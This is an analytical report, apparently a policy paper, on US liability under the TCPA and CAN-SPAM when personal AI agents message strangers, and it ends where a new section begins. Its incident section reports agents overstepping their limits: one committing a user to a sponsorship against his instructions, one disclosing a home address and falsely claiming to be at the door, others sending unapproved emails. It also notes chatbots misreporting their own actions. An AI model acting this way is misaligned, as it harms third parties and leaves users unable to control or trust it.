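# Liability when personal AI agents send unsolicited messages to third parties

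## How personal AI agents come to message strangers

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one person, the user, through that person's accounts and can send messages without the user approving each one. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text. These agents email, text, phone and direct-message other people while running the user's errands, and some of those people never agreed to hear from them. When such a message annoys someone, costs them money or harms them, it isn't obvious whether the user, the company that made the agent, the supplier of its language model or the service that carried the message should be liable.

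In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) is the main federal law on robocalls and telemarketing, and a 2003 law known as CAN-SPAM governs commercial email. Congress wrote both before personal AI agents existed, mainly to regulate businesses that call or write to people in bulk. How poorly the laws fit a private person whose software writes to a few strangers overnight depends on details such as who picked the recipients, whether anyone saw the text before it was sent, and whether anyone had asked for a message.

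OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent (anyone can download its code and change it), appeared in November 2025 and spread among software engineers. Meta aimed its agent, Muse, at the general public; *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) reported the launch on 8 September. Later that month, OpenAI released "always-on" agents called dots. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) says they keep working toward a user's goals after the chat window closes.

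### From instruction to sent message

An ordinary chatbot can't message a stranger by itself. If a user asks it to draft an email, it returns text, and the user decides whether to send it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on civil liability for harm by agents, uses this as the baseline for describing how agents differ. An agent uses the same kind of model but runs it in a loop, as *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) explains. Software gives the model the user's instruction and a list of tools, such as one that searches the web and one that sends email. The model outputs the name of a tool and the details to pass to it. The software runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next step.

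In Yao's timeline, the user gives an instruction, the agent breaks it into smaller goals, and then it makes a series of tool calls whose results can change those goals. At any point, the agent can depart from what the user meant, what the developer expected, or both. For example, the investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct, an AI assistant still in private access in the summer of 2026, to find open dinner reservations. But it booked one, and he owed a $200 cancellation fee, according to a *Forbes* report retold in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026).

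To message a stranger, an agent needs access to an account that can send messages. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which users choose which apps to connect and whether Muse may only read their email or also send it on their behalf. Muse can use the stored login details without seeing them. OpenAI's dots connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge, and freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage among the channels that run through OpenClaw's single gateway. Messages sent through these accounts usually come from the user's own address or number, so they look to the recipient like messages from the user.

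Many instructions to personal agents have no natural end. "Sell my keyboard" stops applying once the keyboard is sold, but "find me clients" could still be producing emails months later, when the user has forgotten about it. When a user shares a goal with Muse, the agent makes a plan and then "advances the work on its own", in Meta's words. It also remembers details the user mentioned once and makes suggestions unprompted.

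Agents also start work without a new instruction. OpenClaw's spring 2026 documentation describes a "heartbeat", a scheduled turn in which the model checks whether anything needs attention. It ran every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of login. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a later version in which these checks became ordinary scheduled jobs, each with its own prompt and settings for where the output goes. The stated purpose of the heartbeat was to bring things to the user's notice, and most runs presumably bother nobody else. But an agent with permission to send messages can send one while the user is asleep. A person set the schedule, though not always the user, because the spring version used the developer's default unless the user changed it.

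Strangers become involved at the next step, when recipients are chosen. Sometimes the user names the person to contact. Sometimes the user only describes a kind of person ("someone who can get me a speaking slot"), and the agent searches the web for people who fit and ways to reach them. Sometimes the user has mentioned nobody, and the agent comes up with both the idea of writing and the addressee. Drafting the message is technically the least remarkable step, but it matters to the recipient because an agent that uses the user's account will often write in the first person. One user told Muse to keep its messages to buyers "short, casual, and human", and a buyer had no way to tell them from messages a human had typed.

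The last step is sending the message, with or without the user's approval. Meta states that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and that a separate program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Other products let the user turn off the check. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, records that Anthropic's assistant Claude can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without the user's approval if the user enables this. Andrew Lee, whose company Shortwave makes an agent called Tasklet, recommends letting the agent draft any number of emails but not letting it send one unchecked.

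Whether an agent asks for approval before sending a message is a setting that the user can change in one tap, sometimes without much thought. The same agent can draft messages for approval one day and send them on its own the next, so it would be a mistake to classify products by whether they ask.

### The parties, and two kinds of rule

Besides the user, there are four parties to distinguish. The developer is the company or project that makes the agent. The model provider supplies the underlying language model, if the developer does not. The carrier is the phone company, email host, messaging app, or messaging software supplier that transmits the message. The recipient is the third party who gets the message and has no agreement about it with the user or the developer.

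The number of separate people or companies filling these roles varies a lot. With OpenClaw, an open-source project with many contributors, each role can belong to a different party. According to freeCodeCamp, the user can choose a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, or run one on their own machine. If the agent sends texts through iMessage, Apple carries them but has no role in the agent. A user can also rewrite part of the code, which blurs the line between user and developer. Meta, by contrast, makes both the Muse agent and its model (Muse Spark), and it also carries the message when the agent writes to somebody on Facebook Marketplace. An argument that only the carrier, or only the model provider, is blameless does little to protect Meta from liability, because Meta fills all three roles.

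An agent's users accept terms of service and can look at their settings, and some products show them a log of what the agent did. People who receive the agent's messages have none of these, so any protection they have must come from general law or from rules that the carrier chooses to enforce against the sender.

The two basic kinds of rules about unwanted messages are opt-in rules, which forbid a message until the recipient agrees to it, and opt-out rules, which allow messages until the recipient objects. US law uses both. Very roughly, the TCPA requires consent before certain automated calls and texts, while CAN-SPAM allows commercial emails until the recipient opts out.

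The choice between opt-in and opt-out rules matters more for agents than for a marketing department. Strangers have almost never opted in, so an agent's first message to one will usually break any opt-in rule that covers it. An opt-out rule permits that first message, and the difficulty is then in handling refusals. The agent may see a reply saying "stop" that the user never reads, and somebody has to make sure the agent still honors it at the next scheduled run. Each opt-out also applies to only one sender. That is tolerable when a few hundred companies write to a person, but if very many individuals each have an agent that writes only once, every message could comply with the rule and the recipient's refusals would achieve almost nothing.

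### Incidents in 2026

One of the first cases to reach the press was a malfunction. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, started using OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 to email himself a news digest at 5:30 each morning. He then gave it access to iMessage. By his account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reported the story on 4 February, and The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* is a longer version. The figure of 500 covers only the messages to the couple; it is unclear how many went to other people, who are the third parties relevant to this report. Boyd called the software dangerous and patched it himself. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the tool was unfinished and "meant for tech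 savvy people", and that the main security breaches came from users who had not read the guidelines.

In the Davos case the user did want strangers contacted. One evening in January, Sebastian Heyneman, founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked his agent (Lee's Tasklet) to arrange a speech for him at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Switzerland. While he slept, the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. In the morning Heyneman found that it had agreed, against his instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The *New York Times* reported this in March; The Star's *AI agents* (2026) reprints the article in full. Public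 attention went to the sponsorship, which raises a question about an agent's authority to make deals. The texts to strangers, which Heyneman had more or less asked for, drew much less notice.

The most widely shared incident involved Muse and happened within weeks of its launch. Matt Robb, a Toronto tech reviewer, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings in late September as an experiment. It accepted an offer for a used keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer was standing outside, replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb told Sataua that he had known nothing about any of this. While Meta was still investigating, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorization it already had.

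Details in the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly make the second reading more plausible than the headlines did. Robb had entered his address himself as the pickup location. When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time", expecting that it would still consult him before accepting an offer. Asked later why it had shared the address, Muse answered that it had taken the pickup location and the approval of automatic replies together as permission, though a language model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. The blog also reports Robb's claim that he told Muse to stop giving out the address, but that it did so again when he tested it with friends.

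The buyer had written first, in answer to a public listing, so Muse's replies were not unsolicited in the ordinary sense. They did harm because they contained a private address and a false statement that kept a man and his family waiting at a door nobody would open. Rules about consent to being contacted would not have helped the buyer.

The evidence for the email to the FBI is much weaker. On 20 September 2026, Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reported a user's claim that ChatGPT had used a linked Gmail account to write to the bureau without permission. The claim rests on screenshots of a Reddit discussion. Katie Miller shared them on X the same day, and they had drawn more than 8.2 million views when IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) examined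 the claim. IBTimes UK found no independent evidence that the email was sent. The screenshots mostly show the chatbot's own account of its actions, and chatbots sometimes describe actions they never took. The email may have been sent, but no conclusion should depend on it.

In August 2026 Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that the AI agent Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) records that the email was innocuous, that she disconnected the agent from her email anyway, and that the operator, Spear Street Technology, later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. The incident is good evidence that the agent sent email without approval, but it isn't evidence that the agent contacted a stranger, because the entry doesn't identify the recipient, who may well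 have been someone she knew.

Agents have also made at least one reported phone call. Vogel, who runs EqualAI, a non-profit that works on AI governance, writes that banks disclosed a case in October in which an agent rang a bank "without authorization" to file a complaint, which could mean without the customer's permission or without the bank's. She also cites a count by the security firm Manifold of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, 42 of which came to light in the four months before she wrote. The count covers agent failures of every kind, so it doesn't show how common unwanted messages are. But the median incident took 70 days to surface, which suggests that the known cases are a fraction of the total, and a stranger who gets an odd email from a real person's address will normally just delete it.

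### Four test cases

These incidents are poor tests of legal rules because each one mixes several problems, and most of the facts come from one person with a grievance. This report therefore uses four invented cases with fixed facts. In all of them, no recipient has agreed in advance to hear from the user or the agent. The user and the recipients live in the United States, except where the report places them in another country for comparison.

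In the restaurant calls, a user wants a table for dinner and has an agent phone 12 restaurants in a synthetic voice, with no human on the line at the user's end. The agent takes the numbers from the restaurants' own listings, and 5 of the 12 turn out to be mobile phones. Kyle Wild, a software engineer whom the *New York Times* interviewed for its article on the Davos case, already does something similar by having his agent text restaurants and other businesses. Users may also have fewer alternatives in future, since the booking service Resy has warned, according to Axios, that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents there. Almost everything about the case is harmless, because the user asked for exactly these calls and restaurants generally want bookings. If the calls are still unlawful, the reason must be the artificial voice and the type of phone it reached, so this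 case isolates the question of voice.

The introduction emails begin when a freelance designer tells an agent to "find me clients". The agent collects addresses from websites and emails 200 strangers from the designer's account, offering design work. The designer doesn't see the list or the wording before the emails go out. The agent did roughly what the designer wanted, by a method the designer left open. The question is whether a message that a self-employed person's agent writes to win work counts as commercial mail, with the duties that come with it.

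The runaway texts case resembles Boyd's experience, with assumed facts where the real ones are uncertain. A user connects an agent to a phone's messaging app for an everyday task. A fault then sends 500 texts, some to the user's contacts and some to strangers whose numbers were in old message threads. None of the texts advertises anything, and nobody, including the developer, wanted any of them sent, so the case isolates malfunction. Rules that require a sales purpose or a person who decided to send the texts are hard to apply here, yet the recipients are as pestered as they would be by a marketing campaign.

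In the last case, the unprompted email, an agent has permission to read and send the user's mail. During a scheduled check, it sends a single email to a stranger about the user's affairs, though the user never told it to contact anyone. Unlike in the runaway texts, no component has obviously failed. The loop ran as built, the account access was genuine, and the email may even be polite and accurate. The hardest of the four questions is whether giving the agent the power to send mail is enough to make this message the user's own.

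## When an agent's phone call or text is a robocall under US law

In the United States, an AI agent's phone call can be illegal under the TCPA even if it is short, polite and welcome. Congress passed the law in 1991 to deal with recorded sales pitches and automatic dialing machines. Its current text, *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* (section 227 of title 47 of the U.S. Code), contains two separate sets of restrictions. Subsection (b) covers machines that dial automatically and voices that don't come from a live person. Subsection (c) covers sales calls, including those that a human dials and speaks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, writes the detailed rules under both.

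The main ban in subsection (b) makes it unlawful for "any person" to "make any call" to a mobile number "using any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice", except in emergencies or with the "prior express consent of the called party". A second ban covers calls to a "residential telephone line", but only those in an artificial or prerecorded voice. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order from September, uses "robocall" in a matching sense, to mean any call or text from an automatic dialing system and any call in an artificial or prerecorded voice.

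One person making a single call about dinner can break this law, because neither ban depends on the number of calls, on the caller being a business or on a sales purpose. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, noted that it had already rejected an attempt to limit the mobile ban to advertising and telemarketing.

### Synthetic voices

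In early 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a robocall that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to suggest they skip the primary, according to AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). In February 2024, the FCC issued a declaratory ruling, an official statement of how it reads an existing statute, that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the TCPA. The law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts* (2024) that callers using such a voice must therefore get consent first, give certain information about who is responsible for the call, and offer certain ways to opt out.

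Many lower courts used to treat formal FCC interpretations as binding. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute about faxed advertisements, the Supreme Court held that trial judges must interpret the statute independently, respecting the agency's view without being bound by it. A restaurant that sues over an agent's call can still cite the FCC's 2024 ruling, but the judge may disagree with it.

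The loss probably matters little here, because the statute's wording leads to the same result without the FCC's help. Speech synthesizers already existed when Congress passed the statute in 1991. "Artificial" also has to cover something that "prerecorded" does not, and a voice that software generates during the call is the obvious candidate. A defendant could cite *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit quoted a dictionary definition of "voice" as sound from "the human larynx", but under that definition no voice could be artificial, and the court used it only to show that a written text isn't a voice.

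A better argument for the defendant is that a recording is a nuisance because it keeps talking whatever the listener says, whereas an agent can answer a question, apologize and hang up. This is a fair point about policy but a weak reading of the statute, because the majority in *Howard* described the nuisance as hearing an artificial or prerecorded voice "rather than the voice of a live person", and an agent's call fits that description.

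*Howard* does narrow the ban in another way, by limiting it to calls that begin with a recorded voice. In October 2020, the Republican National Committee sent Jacob Howard a campaign text with a video of Ivanka Trump attached. The video downloaded automatically but played only if he tapped it. The Ninth Circuit rejected his claim by two votes to one in January 2026. The majority reasoned that the statute's verbs, "make" and "initiate", refer to how a call begins. On this reading, a live caller may say hello and then ask whether the other person will listen to a recording or take an automated survey. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson objected in dissent that the majority had in effect rewritten "make any call" as "begin any call".

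A user could take advantage of this by speaking the first sentence ("Hi, do you mind if my assistant books a table?") and then handing the call to the agent. That would probably work in the nine western states, but the user would lose most of the convenience of having an agent make the calls. *Howard* doesn't help the user in the restaurant calls, because the synthetic voice always speaks first.

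The FCC (2024) also published a proposal in September 2024 to define "AI-generated calls", require callers to disclose them, and require anyone asking for consent to such calls to mention the AI. EPIC, a privacy organization, wanted disclosure at the start of calls that imitate a particular person without that person's consent. It considered the existing rules on artificial voices sufficient for informational calls that imitate nobody. An FCC proposal isn't binding until the commissioners adopt it, and the robocall rule changes they adopted in autumn 2026 deal with refusals and bank fraud alerts.

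### Which phones the bans protect

In the restaurant example, the user's agent reached five mobile phones and seven landlines. The ban on robocalls to mobiles applies to "any telephone number assigned to" a cellular service, so a chef's mobile is covered even if the chef uses it only for bookings.

The seven landlines are different because a restaurant's line isn't residential. The first ban protects some landlines, including emergency lines, patients' rooms in hospitals, and "any service for which the called party is charged for the call". The FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide* lists toll-free lines among the protected ones, so a restaurant that advertises an 800 number might have a claim. The ban doesn't cover ordinary business landlines. Congress seems to have noticed this gap, since it told the FCC to "consider prescribing regulations" that would let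 businesses avoid artificial-voice calls.

Americans can keep their number when they switch from a landline to a mobile, so the user can't tell from the number which kind of phone it reaches. A developer could have the agent look the number up first. Not knowing that a number belongs to a mobile is no defense under the ban, but it can affect the amount of damages.

The FCC has granted wide exemptions for calls to homes. Congress let it exempt calls "not made for a commercial purpose", along with commercial calls that carry no advertising and don't harm privacy. Under one exemption, which the trial court applied in *Howard*, a tax-exempt nonprofit may call a home line up to three times in 30 days without consent if it honors requests to stop. Another exemption covers commercial calls that aren't telemarketing. An agent that calls a private seller's home landline to ask about a used sofa is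 therefore probably within the rules.

The exemptions for mobiles are much narrower. The FCC may exempt calls that cost the called party nothing, and in 2015 it exempted banks' fraud warnings to customers. It has no such exemption for calls that run a private person's errands. In August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked for permission to make non-commercial political calls to mobiles in artificial voices, including AI voices, without consent. The FCC invited responses in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), and The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the request as pending on 20 October. Granting it would not cover a call to make a dinner reservation, but the same power could support an exemption for those calls too.

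The rules for calls that use a synthetic voice depend on the type of line. An agent may call a restaurant's landline without consent, and probably the owner's home landline too, but it needs consent before calling the owner's mobile with the same question.

### Consent and its withdrawal

The user's best defense in the restaurant calls is that the restaurants consented by publishing their numbers. In 1992 the FCC said that people who knowingly release a phone number have in effect given permission to call it, unless they say otherwise. A restaurant that prints "call to reserve" next to its number wants calls about reservations.

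One objection is that the statute requires "express" consent, and the restaurant has expressed nothing to this caller. Another is that inviting calls isn't the same as inviting synthetic voices. The FCC's 2024 proposal helps the user somewhat against the second objection. It would require callers to mention AI when they ask for consent, and there would be little point in that if the existing rules plainly required it already. After *McLaughlin*, a judge may also reject the 1992 view altogether. The defense is plausible for a reservation and much weaker for anything else. A restaurant that says "call to reserve" is hardly inviting calls from an agent selling menu designs, and the FCC's rules require written consent for marketing robocalls in any case.

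In 2015 the FCC decided that people could revoke their consent in any reasonable manner, and in 2024 it listed three methods that always count: an automated opt-out during the call, a reply such as "stop" to a text, and a website or phone number that the caller provides for opting out. The FCC adopted the September 2026 draft, which loosened these rules for callers. According to Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026), the final order came out on 1 October and was to take effect on 25 November.

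A caller may now choose one of the three methods and ignore refusals that arrive any other way, if it clearly discloses that method in the call or text. It may also treat a refusal of one kind of informational message, such as payment reminders, as applying only to that kind. Refusing in response to a marketing call still ends consent to all marketing calls from that caller.

These changes suit companies with compliance departments. A private user is unlikely to designate an opt-out method, and callers who designate none must still accept refusals made in any reasonable manner. Suppose a plumber once agreed to calls from a customer's agent and now tells the agent, "Don't have that thing ring me again." This ends the consent, even if the customer never hears about it. The agent then has to record the refusal and check the record before every later call, including scheduled calls weeks later.

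### Texts and automatic dialers

A text has no voice, so an agent that sends one can break the bans in subsection (b) only by using an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. Congress defined this as equipment that has the "capacity" to use "a random or sequential number generator" for storing or producing the numbers it calls, and can then dial them. In the early 1990s, such machines called every number in a block in order and could tie up all the lines of a hospital or business.

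In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court settled how to read the definition of an autodialer. Facebook had texted login alerts to Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account. The Department of Justice (2020) addressed in its brief whether a device could be an autodialer if it stored numbers and dialed them without using a random or sequential number generator. The justices ruled unanimously that it could not, because the device must use such a generator either to store the numbers or to produce them. Facebook's system texted numbers it already had.

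An agent that texts numbers it finds in the user's contacts, in old message threads or on websites probably isn't an autodialer. Like Facebook's system in Facebook v. Duguid, it doesn't use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce those numbers.

The word "capacity" complicates this, because a general-purpose agent could easily write a short program that generates numbers in sequence and texts each of them. If that ability were enough, every agent would be an autodialer, and so would every laptop and most phones. In *Duguid*, the Court rejected the broader definition partly because it would have covered nearly all modern mobile phones. A judge would therefore probably look at what the agent actually did.

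The case would be closer if an agent made up phone numbers and texted them. Language models sometimes invent plausible details, and they usually choose each next piece of text partly at random, so a lawyer could credibly argue that the numbers came from a random number generator. That argument isn't available for the runaway texts, because their numbers come from old threads.

In May 2026, Joe Shields petitioned the FCC to declare that a mass-texting system is an autodialer if its human involvement is a "perfunctory human being" who clicks "send" thousands of times an hour. If the FCC agreed, a high-volume agent might count as an autodialer even if its user quickly tapped to approve each message. But his theory fits poorly with *Duguid*, which depends on where the numbers came from rather than who pressed the button, and courts wouldn't have to follow the FCC if it agreed with him.

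Subsection (b) applies to a text only if the text is a "call." The Ninth Circuit held in 2009 that it is, partly out of deference to the FCC. In *Howard*, the court reached the same conclusion without deferring to the agency. It relied on a 1981 dictionary that defined a call as an attempt to get in touch with a person by telephone, and reasoned that an arriving text lights up the screen, buzzes or makes a sound much as a ringing phone does. Howard lost on other grounds, so this point didn't decide his case.

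### Sales calls and the do-not-call rules

Subsection (c) is the basis for the national do-not-call registry, on which people can list their home and personal mobile numbers. It covers any "telephone solicitation", which means a call or message "for the purpose of encouraging the purchase or rental of" property, goods or services, or investment in them. The definition excludes calls to people who gave permission or who already do business with the caller, and calls by tax-exempt nonprofits.

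In *Hulce v. Zipongo Inc* (2025), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, considered how much selling makes a call or text a solicitation. Foodsmart had sent James Hulce about twenty calls and texts offering nutrition advice, although his number was on the Do Not Call registry and he had asked the company to stop. The advice was free to him because his health plan paid. The majority held that a solicitation must be meant to persuade somebody to pay, and that Foodsmart had only been trying to persuade Hulce to use a free service. Judge Michael Brennan dissented, arguing that it was enough that Foodsmart wanted a purchase to result, whoever made it.

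On either view, the restaurant calls aren't solicitations, because the user is the buyer. The runaway texts aren't either, because they promote nothing. The subsection would matter if the freelance designer's agent had sent its 200 introductions by text instead of email. Those texts would offer the designer's services for pay, so sending them to numbers on the registry would break the do-not-call rules.

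The recipients would still find it hard to sue. Subsection (c)(5) allows a lawsuit only if the same entity has made "more than one telephone call" to the recipient within a year. If the designer's agent writes once to each person, no recipient has a claim, even if fifty other designers' agents also write to each of them once. A sender also has a defense if it took due care to establish reasonable procedures to prevent unlawful solicitations. That defense makes sense for a company with a call center, but it isn't clear what it would require of someone working alone who relied on a developer's settings.

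A second obstacle appeared on 14 July 2026, when the Seventh Circuit decided *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*. Blackstone, which sells home sleep tests, had sent marketing texts to people who had asked it to stop, some by replying "STOP" (Barnes & Thornburg, *Seventh Circuit Limits TCPA Lawsuits Over Marketing Text Messages*, 2026). The three judges agreed that these people couldn't sue under subsection (c)(5) because a text isn't a "telephone call". According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the judges gave the term its ordinary meaning in 1991, when dictionaries defined a telephone call as communication by sound, and nobody sent a text message until 1992.

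*Steidinger* interprets "telephone call" in subsection (c)(5), while *Howard* interprets "any call" in subsection (b), so a judge could follow both. American Legal Blogger (2026) stresses that *Steidinger* did not hold that subsection (b) excludes texts. The law firm Fox Rothschild nevertheless calls the rulings a direct conflict that the Supreme Court will eventually have to resolve.

The courts' reasoning does conflict. If a call is any attempt to get in touch by telephone, texts are calls under both provisions, but if a call is communication by sound, it is hard to count texts as calls under either. The statute's wording gives *Steidinger* some support, because Congress wrote "telephone call or message" when it defined solicitation but only "telephone call" when it created the right to sue. Most trial judges have disagreed with *Steidinger*. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs counted at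 least 10 decisions in a year holding that texts aren't telephone calls under this provision, and at least twice as many holding that they are. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. In *Duguid*, neither side disputed that the TCPA covers texts, so the justices assumed that it does.

WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) explains that, for now, *Steidinger* binds courts in only three states and does not affect state telemarketing laws, some of which explicitly cover texts. Florida's Telephone Solicitation Act, under which the plaintiffs in *Steidinger* had also sued, includes texts in its definition of a sales call. It requires written consent if the sender uses an automated system for "the selection and dialing" of numbers. An agent that picks its own recipients fits that description far better than it fits the federal definition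 of an autodialer. Since 2023, however, a recipient in Florida has had to reply "STOP" and give the sender 15 days before suing over further texts. Texas extended its telephone solicitation law to texts in 2025. Both states' laws apply only to selling, so they could apply to the designer but not the user in either of the telephone cases.

### What the two cases would cost

A person who receives a call that violates subsection (b) can sue for actual losses or $500 per violation, whichever is more. If the defendant acted "willfully or knowingly", the judge may triple the award. If the user counts as the person who made the restaurant calls and the consent defense fails, the user would owe $2,500 for the five calls to mobiles, or $7,500 if the judge triples the award, and nothing for the seven calls to ordinary landlines.

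Tripling the damages would be harsh if the user did not know that any of the numbers were mobiles. Judges have disagreed about whether "knowingly" requires knowing that the call is unlawful or only knowing that one is making it. Under the second reading, almost every deliberate call counts as knowing.

The user would probably never pay any of this. A restaurant owner would have to go to court over $500, and the TCPA doesn't make the loser pay the winner's lawyer. Lawyers take TCPA cases mainly as class actions, which combine the claims of thousands of people, and five restaurants are too few to justify one. The FCC can also impose penalties, with up to $10,000 extra for intentional violations, but it is unlikely to pursue someone trying to book a table. The developer of a popular agent faces much greater potential liability if the law treats the developer as the caller, because the same $500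 would then apply to every user's calls.

Damages under the TCPA for the runaway texts would probably be zero, whether *Howard* or *Steidinger* is right about the meaning of "call". The agent had no random or sequential number generator, the texts weren't sales messages, and no other part of the TCPA applies. On a broad reading of the statute, 500 messages at $500 each would come to $250,000, or $750,000 if tripled. Even then, the total would probably be lower, because friends who gave the user their numbers have probably consented to texts from that user.

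The TCPA therefore allows $2,500 in damages for five polite calls that most of the recipients were glad to get, but none for 500 junk texts. If the same fault had made the agent call people's mobiles 500 times in a synthetic voice, damages could have reached $250,000, and the plaintiffs wouldn't have needed to prove that it used a number generator. After *Duguid*, the FCC can't fix this disparity by interpretation. Congress would have to change the statute's definition of an autodialer.

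### A law for mass callers and one person's errand

It seems odd to treat someone whose agent calls a restaurant to book a table as a robocaller. Congress was thinking of companies that called thousands of homes, and its stated concern was that residential subscribers found such calls a "nuisance and an invasion of privacy." A restaurant publishes its number so that customers will call, so a booking call hardly invades its privacy. The $500 in statutory damages may also be more than the restaurant would have earned from the dinner.

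Read literally, the statute also covers people who can't speak and use a synthetic voice to make phone calls. They need consent before calling a stranger's mobile. The FCC's 2024 proposal included protection for people with disabilities who use AI on the telephone, and EPIC supported an exemption for voices from assistive devices. This position is humane, but it implies that the ban currently covers even a private individual making one call, since otherwise there would be nothing to exempt.

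The argument for applying the law as written starts from the same congressional findings. Congress recorded that people consider automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message", which makes it hard to justify an exception for callers with an innocent purpose. The volume of calls matters too, even if no single user thinks of themselves as a mass caller. A person who phones restaurants one at a time usually stops at the first free table, because calling is tedious. An agent can call all 12 at once and cancel the bookings it doesn't need. If a thousand people in a city do this in one evening, its restaurants answer 12,000 calls to fill a thousand tables. Tedium used to limit the number of calls, and requiring consent is one of the few things that could limit it now.

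A court would probably apply the ban to the five mobile calls unless it accepted that publishing a number amounts to consent. Judges now put a lot of weight on what a statute's words ordinarily meant when Congress enacted them. That method helped Blackstone because texts didn't exist in 1991, but the same argument is weaker for artificial voices, which did.

The FCC is better placed than a judge to find a compromise, because Congress expressly gave it power to exempt calls to mobile phones that are free to the recipient. An exemption must specify who may call, whom they may call and how many times. A rule could meet these requirements by allowing an individual's agent to call businesses a limited number of times, at the numbers they advertise for bookings, if it honors refusals. Until such a rule exists, a careful developer would have the agent check whether a number is mobile before dialing,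 and leave calls to mobiles to the user.

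## When an agent's email or direct message is spam under US law

CAN-SPAM, chapter 103 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022), is an opt-out law, so an agent can email a chef without prior consent even if it would need consent to phone the chef's mobile. The law sets out what a commercial email must contain and what the sender must do after a recipient opts out.

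Congress also let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set up a national do-not-email registry like the one for phone numbers. The FTC advised against it in 2004, partly because spammers could have used the registry to find working addresses. Recipients therefore still have to opt out of each sender's emails separately.

### What makes an email commercial

Nearly all of CAN-SPAM's duties apply only to a message whose "primary purpose" is "the commercial advertisement or promotion of a commercial product or service". The FTC says in its compliance guide that the law covers more than bulk email and makes no exception for email between businesses, so a single promotional email to a business can break it.

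Under an FTC rule, an email that mixes advertising with other material is generally commercial if a reasonable recipient would conclude from the subject line, or from the body as a whole, that its main purpose is to advertise. Merely naming a company or linking to its website isn't enough.

The introduction emails easily meet this test because they offer the designer's paid services. The definition covers "promotion" as well as advertisement, and it doesn't depend on whether the wording is unique. This answers a possible defense that the agent wrote 200 separate letters, each about the recipient's own website, and that a personal letter isn't an advertisement.

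Suppose the designer wants a salaried job instead, and the agent sends out 200 applications. The better reading is that these emails aren't commercial, because an employer who hires staff isn't ordinarily buying a "commercial service" from them, though one could call a person's labor a service. But almost the same email would be commercial if the designer sent it to propose three months of freelance work.

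The law usually doesn't cover a request for an interview either, because a student or podcaster who wants half an hour of an expert's time isn't selling anything. An email that mainly tries to draw the expert to the podcast's website is riskier, since the law's definition of commercial email includes promoting content on a website "operated for a commercial purpose". Samson's *MySpace Inc. v. Sanford Wallace* describes a 2007 ruling by a federal court in California that relied on this phrase. The court treated Wallace's messages as commercial even though they offered no product and only invited people to visit his websites.

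A complaint to a company or an email asking a restaurant for a table isn't commercial, because the user is a customer and isn't promoting anything.

The used keyboard is the hardest case. If an agent emails strangers to offer it for sale, it is certainly promoting a product, and Congress did not limit the definition to people in business, even though it used the words "trade or business" elsewhere in the same law. But "commercial product" has to mean something narrower than "product", and it is doubtful that someone's used keyboard qualifies. A court would probably excuse a few emails about one keyboard, but it might be less willing to excuse 500.

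An agent's unprompted email falls outside CAN-SPAM if it sells nothing. Even the rule against false headers, which also applies to "transactional or relationship" messages such as account notices, doesn't cover a private email to a stranger. CAN-SPAM wouldn't apply even if the recipient had asked never to hear from the user again. The recipient would have to rely on general tort law, which Congress left in place.

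### The duties, applied to the introduction emails

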